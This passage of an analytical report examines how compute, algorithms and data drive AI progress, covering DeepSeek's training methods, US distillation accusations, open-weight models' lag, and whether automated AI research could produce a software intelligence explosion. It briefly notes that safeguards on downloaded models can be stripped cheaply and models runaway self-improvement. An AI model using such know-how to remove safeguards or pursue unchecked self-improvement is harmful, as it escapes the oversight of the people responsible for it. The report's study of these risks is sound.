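Only the improvements in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they give a 40-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so this shows only that his account is possible. He stresses that he has no experience training language models.

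Byrnes also questions a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips, and the larger system reaches only 40 percent. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, they have improved efficiency by half. But an estimate of the lab's compute based on its number of chips and a constant 60 percent already includes that gain.

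Some data gains also rely on compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. By the usual measure, that is roughly a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But training both models took 103 percent of the compute used for the teacher alone, so the developer saved no training compute, though it did get a second model that needs less compute to run.

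There is also no uniquely correct way to divide credit for progress between algorithms and data when each is worth little without the other. A commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that RL tasks were useless until developers invented a way to train on them, and that a program like AlphaGo Zero uses its algorithm to produce its own data.

### How much does compute explain at the frontier?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared compute with every other source of progress in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. If y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, they assumed that

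ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The last three terms stand for progress shared by all developers, the advantage of a particular developer, and effects specific to one model. Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Shared progress over about two years had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute, which would raise the same score to about 67 percent.

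Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They estimated that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in their last. That increase looks too large. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its records. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute might also explain why they found it unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. Even an increase of a few hundredfold would be far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, though compute would then explain a smaller share of performance.

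Below the frontier, methods and data mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on the same test fell 50-fold. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic data. Part of its advantage therefore probably comes from that data and from the compute behind the larger models that helped produce it.

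### Why the division matters

An algorithm that saves everyone the same proportion of compute is worth most to the companies with the most chips, and one that saves a larger proportion at larger scale widens their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that switching from an LSTM to a transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 40 for a group that trains with 10^17 FLOP and about 8,000 for a company that trains with 10^23 FLOP. Some of the economic return that appears to come from better algorithms therefore comes from owning chips.

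Gains from curated data come partly from spending on data. They continue only while developers keep paying experts or finding better ways to filter the web. Patel and Han's datasets were mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and such selections can improve only so much.

The division also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. Consider a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could reach the capability under the cap after

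ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

It would take two years at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, and about ten at the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would work better than people had thought, with less need to restrict research. Letting training runs grow while trying to suppress new algorithms would work worse, because a good algorithm's advantage is easier to notice in larger runs. How much the gains depend on scale also affects how far automated researchers could get without more chips.

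### Experiments that could separate compute, algorithms and data

Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, at 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. The new recipe's advantage at the smallest scale, when both recipes are trained on the old data, would measure the gain from better algorithms alone. Any growth in that advantage at larger scales would be a return to compute. The old recipe's improvement when trained on the new data would measure how much the data contributes, and the larger runs would show whether that contribution shrinks with scale.

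OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, while a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would need about 580 billion under the 20-to-1 rule. The model would have to train on all of OpenWebText about 64 times, so the experiment would partly measure the harm from repetition. Researchers could avoid this by applying 2019 filtering methods to a much larger collection of web pages. They would also have to test the models on skills that the makers of the newer datasets weren't trying to improve. Otherwise, they might count preparation for a particular test as general progress.

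An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed would take about 70,000 hours to perform 10^23 FLOP. At $3 an hour, each of the four largest runs would cost about $200,000, excluding tuning. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of an older type. A leading lab could easily afford the larger experiment.

Measuring the return to spending on data would take a separate experiment. A lab could hold its recipe and training compute fixed, buy different amounts of expert data and record what each improvement cost, including the compute for any synthetic data. This test matters most for post-training, because it accounts for much of the recent progress and outsiders have almost no data on it.

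## 2025 to 2026: how fast algorithmic ideas reach competitors

A better method gives a company or country an advantage only while its competitors lack it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the reasoning ability that closed models had first reached about four months earlier. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and much of the method. The release started a still unsettled argument over whether good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

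### How DeepSeek cut the cost of training

R1 is a further-trained version of V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a small part of the network chooses a few of many sub-networks to process each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate gives

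6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute, though it would probably have performed somewhat better.

Mixtures of experts were not new, but they are hard to train efficiently. If the network sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty can make the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simpler remedy. Each expert has an adjustable number that makes it more or less likely to be selected, and the training program reduces that number slightly whenever the expert is overloaded.

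DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. It compressed the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. A new schedule let chips keep computing while they exchanged data. This was especially useful because DeepSeek had H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China that exchanges data more slowly.

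To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts each question 16 times, and a program gives each attempt a score r. The size of the adjustment for an attempt depends on

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. This method does not need the second large model that the older standard method uses to estimate how well an attempt is going. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, the experimental version trained with RL alone, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a mathematics contest for strong American school students.

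### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took the dollar figure as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The additional training for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate.

If the final run accounted for 12.3 to 22.6 percent of DeepSeek's compute spending on V3, as Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at two other Chinese companies, the total was roughly $25 million to $45 million, excluding salaries and data. A company that owns its chips also has to pay for them in advance. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would have cost about $61 million.

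On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. R1's success had drawn wide attention to cost figures published a month earlier in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and investors apparently concluded from them that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

That conclusion has been wrong so far, since investment in chips has kept rising. A narrower conclusion has held up: a company with good engineers and a few thousand chips could come within months of the leaders. But coming close on tests had little commercial effect at first. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks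 that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### How methods spread

Methods spread fastest through publication. Any competitor can copy DeepSeek's remedy for overloaded experts from a page of equations. The leading American labs now publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Staff who change jobs carry unpublished ideas with them. California courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements, so a researcher there can join a competitor at once, though trade-secret law forbids taking documents or code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. An offer that large makes sense only if a few people know things that the hiring company would otherwise need a lot of time and compute to discover.

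Open weights reveal a model's design and let anyone adapt it, but they don't show how the developer trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data.

Competitors can also learn that an idea works by seeing a product that uses it. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed competitors that it was worth training models to reason at length with RL. DeepSeek then published its own working method.

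### Why distillation needs a stronger model

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. If the developer runs the teacher itself, it can use the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. For each token, the student's training then minimises

−Σ q(x) · ln p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token x. The sum is smallest when p equals q, so a perfect student would copy the teacher's mistakes too. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, and they train on it as they would on human writing.

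DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on 800,000 examples prepared during R1's development. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that this worked better than training the small models directly with RL. One likely reason is that weak models rarely find a correct solution to learn from. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one, so a student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 500 times as many attempts as a teacher that solves it once in two.

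Distillation requires a teacher model that can already solve the problem, so some developer has to pay for the original discovery. A student can surpass its teacher only with something extra, such as tests that reject wrong answers, several teachers with different strengths, or its own RL training. If every lab relied on distillation alone, the best models would stop improving.

### The American accusations

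Chinese researchers have described in their own papers how they distilled American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

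In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe proxy services that hid where requests came from, subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and attempts to extract the models' reasoning. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

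DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, and critics call it misleading for that reason. At $15 per million tokens, buying 10 billion tokens of answers from a teacher model would cost $150,000, less than 3% of that figure. The large omission is the cost of developing the teacher, and a customer who buys its answers pays only a tiny part of that.

Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of V3's training text, but a lot for post-training. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 8 billion tokens. The alleged volumes are therefore large enough to matter for reasoning and coding skills, but too small to replace pre-training.

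The evidence against DeepSeek is weaker for the original R1 than for later models. The agencies' list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after January 2025. These may have helped DeepSeek improve later versions, but they can't explain the January release that alarmed investors. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough to have been used for the original R1.

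China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so much of the dispute concerns broken contracts and disguised accounts.

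The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. V3's efficiency supports the second view, because training on a chatbot's answers could not have taught DeepSeek how to keep its chips busy. A lab could measure distillation's effect on skills acquired in post-training by training the same base model with and without a teacher model's answers. Another test is whether Chinese models fall further behind once American companies block access, as they should if distillation is the main cause.

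### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with modest budgets will eventually come close to the leaders even without copying them. Their model has a leader and a follower who start with the same training budget. Chips get 1.4 times better per dollar each year and algorithms 2.8 times more efficient, and both developers benefit. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, while the follower's spending stays the same. With C for effective compute, loss follows the scaling law

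L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

The shared improvements multiply the follower's effective compute by g = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader's grows by a factor of 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

ΔL = 1070 · C₀^(−0.155) · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap first widens because the leader's loss falls faster. It then narrows because the leader runs out of loss to remove while the follower continues to improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the widest gap:

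t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 · ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

For a starting budget of $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP in the example, the gap peaks at 0.20. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader by then spends about $340 million per model and the follower still spends $1,000.

A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2026) shows that whether leader and follower converge depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, they always converge because both approach that limit. If it has no upper limit, they converge only when the measure grows more slowly than ln ln C, an extremely slow rate.

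The length of task a model can complete has no obvious upper limit. If a model makes an error on each step with probability ε, and one error ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about

n = 0.69/ε

steps. The table continues the $1,000 example. It assumes that ε is a tenth of the loss above 1.7, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Chance of getting one step right: follower, leader | Steps in a task completed half the time: follower, leader |
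|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 91.5%, 91.5% | 8, 8 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 95.8%, 97.8% | 16, 32 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 99.0%, 99.9% | 67, 490 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 99.6%, 99.98% | 195, 3,800 |

Between years 3 and 15, the follower nearly catches up on single steps but falls far behind on long tasks. A customer who wants short answers checked by a person would eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but a customer who wants an agent to work alone for weeks would still have a reason to. Chess is similar, in that engines keep getting stronger even though one running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

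If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, even a tiny lead is enough to win it every time. But the leader's spending may grow more slowly if revenue doesn't keep up, and the follower would then catch up sooner.

### Methods that stay inside firms

The catch-up model assumes that everyone gets the same algorithmic improvements at the same time. Suppose the follower gets only half of them, measured on a logarithmic scale, so its algorithms improve by a factor of 1.67 a year instead of 2.8. After ten years, the gap in loss is then 0.21 instead of 0.09. Secrecy slows the follower but doesn't stop it, as long as some improvements still leak out. If the best new methods also work better at large scale, the leader pulls ahead even faster.

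Mertens and colleagues looked for the effects of private methods in their comparison of 809 models. Once they controlled for compute and release date, differences between companies accounted for 14 to 18 percent of the variation in performance. Because compute mattered far more at the frontier, they concluded that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

The study's estimate covers more than secret algorithms, because a company's advantage may come from better data, better engineers or a strong teacher model. Companies also don't use their methods consistently. Even after adjusting for developer and date, models in the top tenth were at least 41 times as compute-efficient as those in the bottom tenth, partly because some models weren't built for what the test measures. The study treats each company's advantage as constant over the whole period, so it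 can't show how many months a particular method stayed private.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

By direct measurement, open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags measured at each model's release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. These figures compare only public models, and labs may have had better ones in private.

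A constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in what the models can do. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Task lengths for closed models double every 5.5 months, so the leaders can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When the best closed model manages 12 hours of work, the best open one manages about 7. If the ratio stays the same, the difference will be 40 hours rather than 5 by the time closed models reach 96.

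Many companies find the older capability good enough. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report attributes this use to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it deployed. Both companies run the models without paying the developers.

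The chairmen fear that companies adopting Chinese models because they are cheap will come to depend on them, at a high cost. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a developer can't remove weights from a customer's servers, so a cut-off would mainly deprive customers of later versions. The chairmen's proposals include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

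American and Chinese labs borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models while the US industry complains of distillation.

Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, eleven days after the chairmen's report called for American alternatives. Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Amazon can afford to give a model away because it rents customers the computers they run it on.

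### The value of secrecy

A private method, like an exclusive dataset, is worth roughly the extra profit it brings each month times the number of months before competitors match it. Labs therefore have a strong reason to stop publishing, pay key researchers enough to stay, and hide their models' reasoning.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers can't check reasoning they don't see. The three US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which would harm honest customers whenever the suspicion is wrong. A lab can protect a model best by using it only internally, but then it earns nothing from sales. Firms that are behind have less to hide, and DeepSeek gained worldwide attention by publishing. Companies such as Amazon also gain when free models increase demand for their computers.

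Governments can control chips more easily than methods. The US government can try to block proxy accounts and help labs share warnings, but it can't recall a published paper or a downloaded model. China can narrow the gap cheaply this way, but to the extent that its labs depend on learning from American models, they will remain behind. Its policy of encouraging open weights also gives American competitors access to its labs' improvements.

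For capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, a short lag may be the most important fact. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails closed models by six to seven months at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, according to the House report. Once a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, governments and companies may therefore have only about half a year to fix their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model.

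## 2025 to 2026: does automated AI research escape the limits of compute and data?

People have come up with most of the ideas behind better algorithms. If AI systems took over this work, a company might improve its models quickly without waiting for new chip factories or more human writing. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips because AI systems improve the software that runs on them. Whether this can happen depends mainly on how much experimental compute better thinking can replace.

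### How progress could feed on itself

The number of automated researchers a lab can run depends on how many chips it has and how efficiently its models use them. If a lab sets aside a million chips and each automated researcher needs 100, it can run 10,000 researchers. If they find a way to do the same work with half the compute, the lab can run 20,000 on the same chips, and the larger team may find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so the next one takes more work.

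The returns to research, r, show which effect is stronger. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that if doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, the returns are r. At an r of 1 efficiency doubles, and at an r of 2 it quadruples. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. A fully automated team is also twice as large after each doubling, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

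2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 whenever r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work and that they never run short of compute for experiments.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms of these two factors gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a somewhat higher r. They guessed that an explosion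 had about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten.

The table applies the formula to the central estimates that Tadepalli collected. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At a steady pace, they would take ten times as long as the first doubling.

| Evidence | r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings compared with the first |
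|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 times as long | 3.5 times as long |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 | 8.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 | 20.6 |

Four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. A value slightly above 1 would also make little practical difference. At 1.07, a thousandfold gain would arrive only about 18 percent sooner than at a steady pace. All these estimates come from periods when researchers' compute was growing rapidly, which it would not be in a software-only explosion.

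### Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the thinking that people or AI systems do, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula becomes

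F = 2KL/(K + L)

A lab that starts with K and L both equal to 1 has an F of 1. With the same compute, ten times as much labour raises F to 1.82, and 100 times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of labour can raise it above 2. With equal weights and σ below 1, the general ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
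| 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. When σ is exactly 1, research effort has no ceiling, but the labour that AI adds counts only in proportion to its weight, so accelerating progress requires r(1 − γ) > 1. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, and none of the central estimates in the first table is that high. An r above 1 is enough only if σ is above 1.

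To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If a lab keeps its costs as low as possible, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs used far more of it per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced K with the number of such experiments a lab could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ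 because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. A later estimate by Epoch AI implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research in 2024 as for its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. The assumption is most damaging to the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same at every lab in every year, leaving no variation in the input whose importance Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

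An experiment inside a lab could provide better evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI systems as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

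### Why substitution might be easier in AI research

Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply that unlimited labour would speed up production by between 2 and 100 times. For American manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 implies a maximum speed-up of 5 or 6 times. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that AI research is probably less constrained than these estimates suggest.

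Part of Davidson's case is that the estimates of σ usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it many thousandfold. The estimates also mostly cover short periods. Over longer ones, firms find production methods that suit the inputs they have, and σ appears closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast-working AI systems could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. That may be true of the planning, but the lab would also have to test a new way of doing research in experiments, which faster planning would not speed up.

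Economists' figures also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, but automated researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. This suggests that talent matters a great deal, though eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best human researchers became the best while using plenty of compute.

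Davidson's most important argument is that compute is only a means of running experiments, so when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence that small experiments are enough, because much of the measured algorithmic progress in that decade may have come from the growth of training runs itself.

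Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, as the table above shows, compute hardly limits the gains from the first hundredfold increase in labour but limits later gains a lot. But he reaches this range partly by rejecting ceilings he finds too low, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. Overall, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, that growth equals a little over four years of progress.

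### Measuring research judgement

Davidson's argument requires AI systems that get more out of each experiment. By late 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had measured this ability directly on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret their results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

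Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached an equally good result in less than half the computing time. The compute efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. On average, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and one by a human expert cost $9,123.

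Better judgement of this kind acts like extra compute. In the example with σ at 0.5, multiplying the value of each experiment by 2.3 raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. Further gains would raise it again, so the ceiling stops progress only if judgement stops improving. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in what they call a naive extrapolation. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone produced runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent.

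Several of their other results suggest caution. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so models have mainly become quicker at reaching what experts reach. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it often is in real research, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. Forcing Opus 5.0 to think more while experiments ran raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 percent at 53 percent higher total cost, but the uncertainty interval included no gain.

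None of the 540 AI solutions examined contained a basic component missing from the published literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not require such inventions. The results do show that AI's advantage so far lies in combining and adjusting known methods. It is unknown whether these gains would carry over to experiments on thousands of chips.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among the researchers themselves. Spending more on AI labour can also stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which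 agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The researchers assume that r is 1, which means research effort must also grow to 2.7 times its previous level to maintain that pace of improvement. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 6.5-point gain multiplies research effort by more than 2.7, which is about 15 percent per point.

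By their rough calculation, it wasn't yet that strong. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was uncertain. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is too high, but even if it is right, the gain averages about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a factor of 1.8 over 6.5 points. The gain per point has probably been rising, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

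TasteVal adds a second way for capability to help, because better judgement makes experiments more productive. Its trend since December 2025 implies a 2.7-fold gain over 6.5 points, almost exactly the threshold, but this gain applies only to the experimental part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that the combined loop would probably sustain itself in a fully automated lab. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

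Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that a single index combines. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already handles, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding automated labour.

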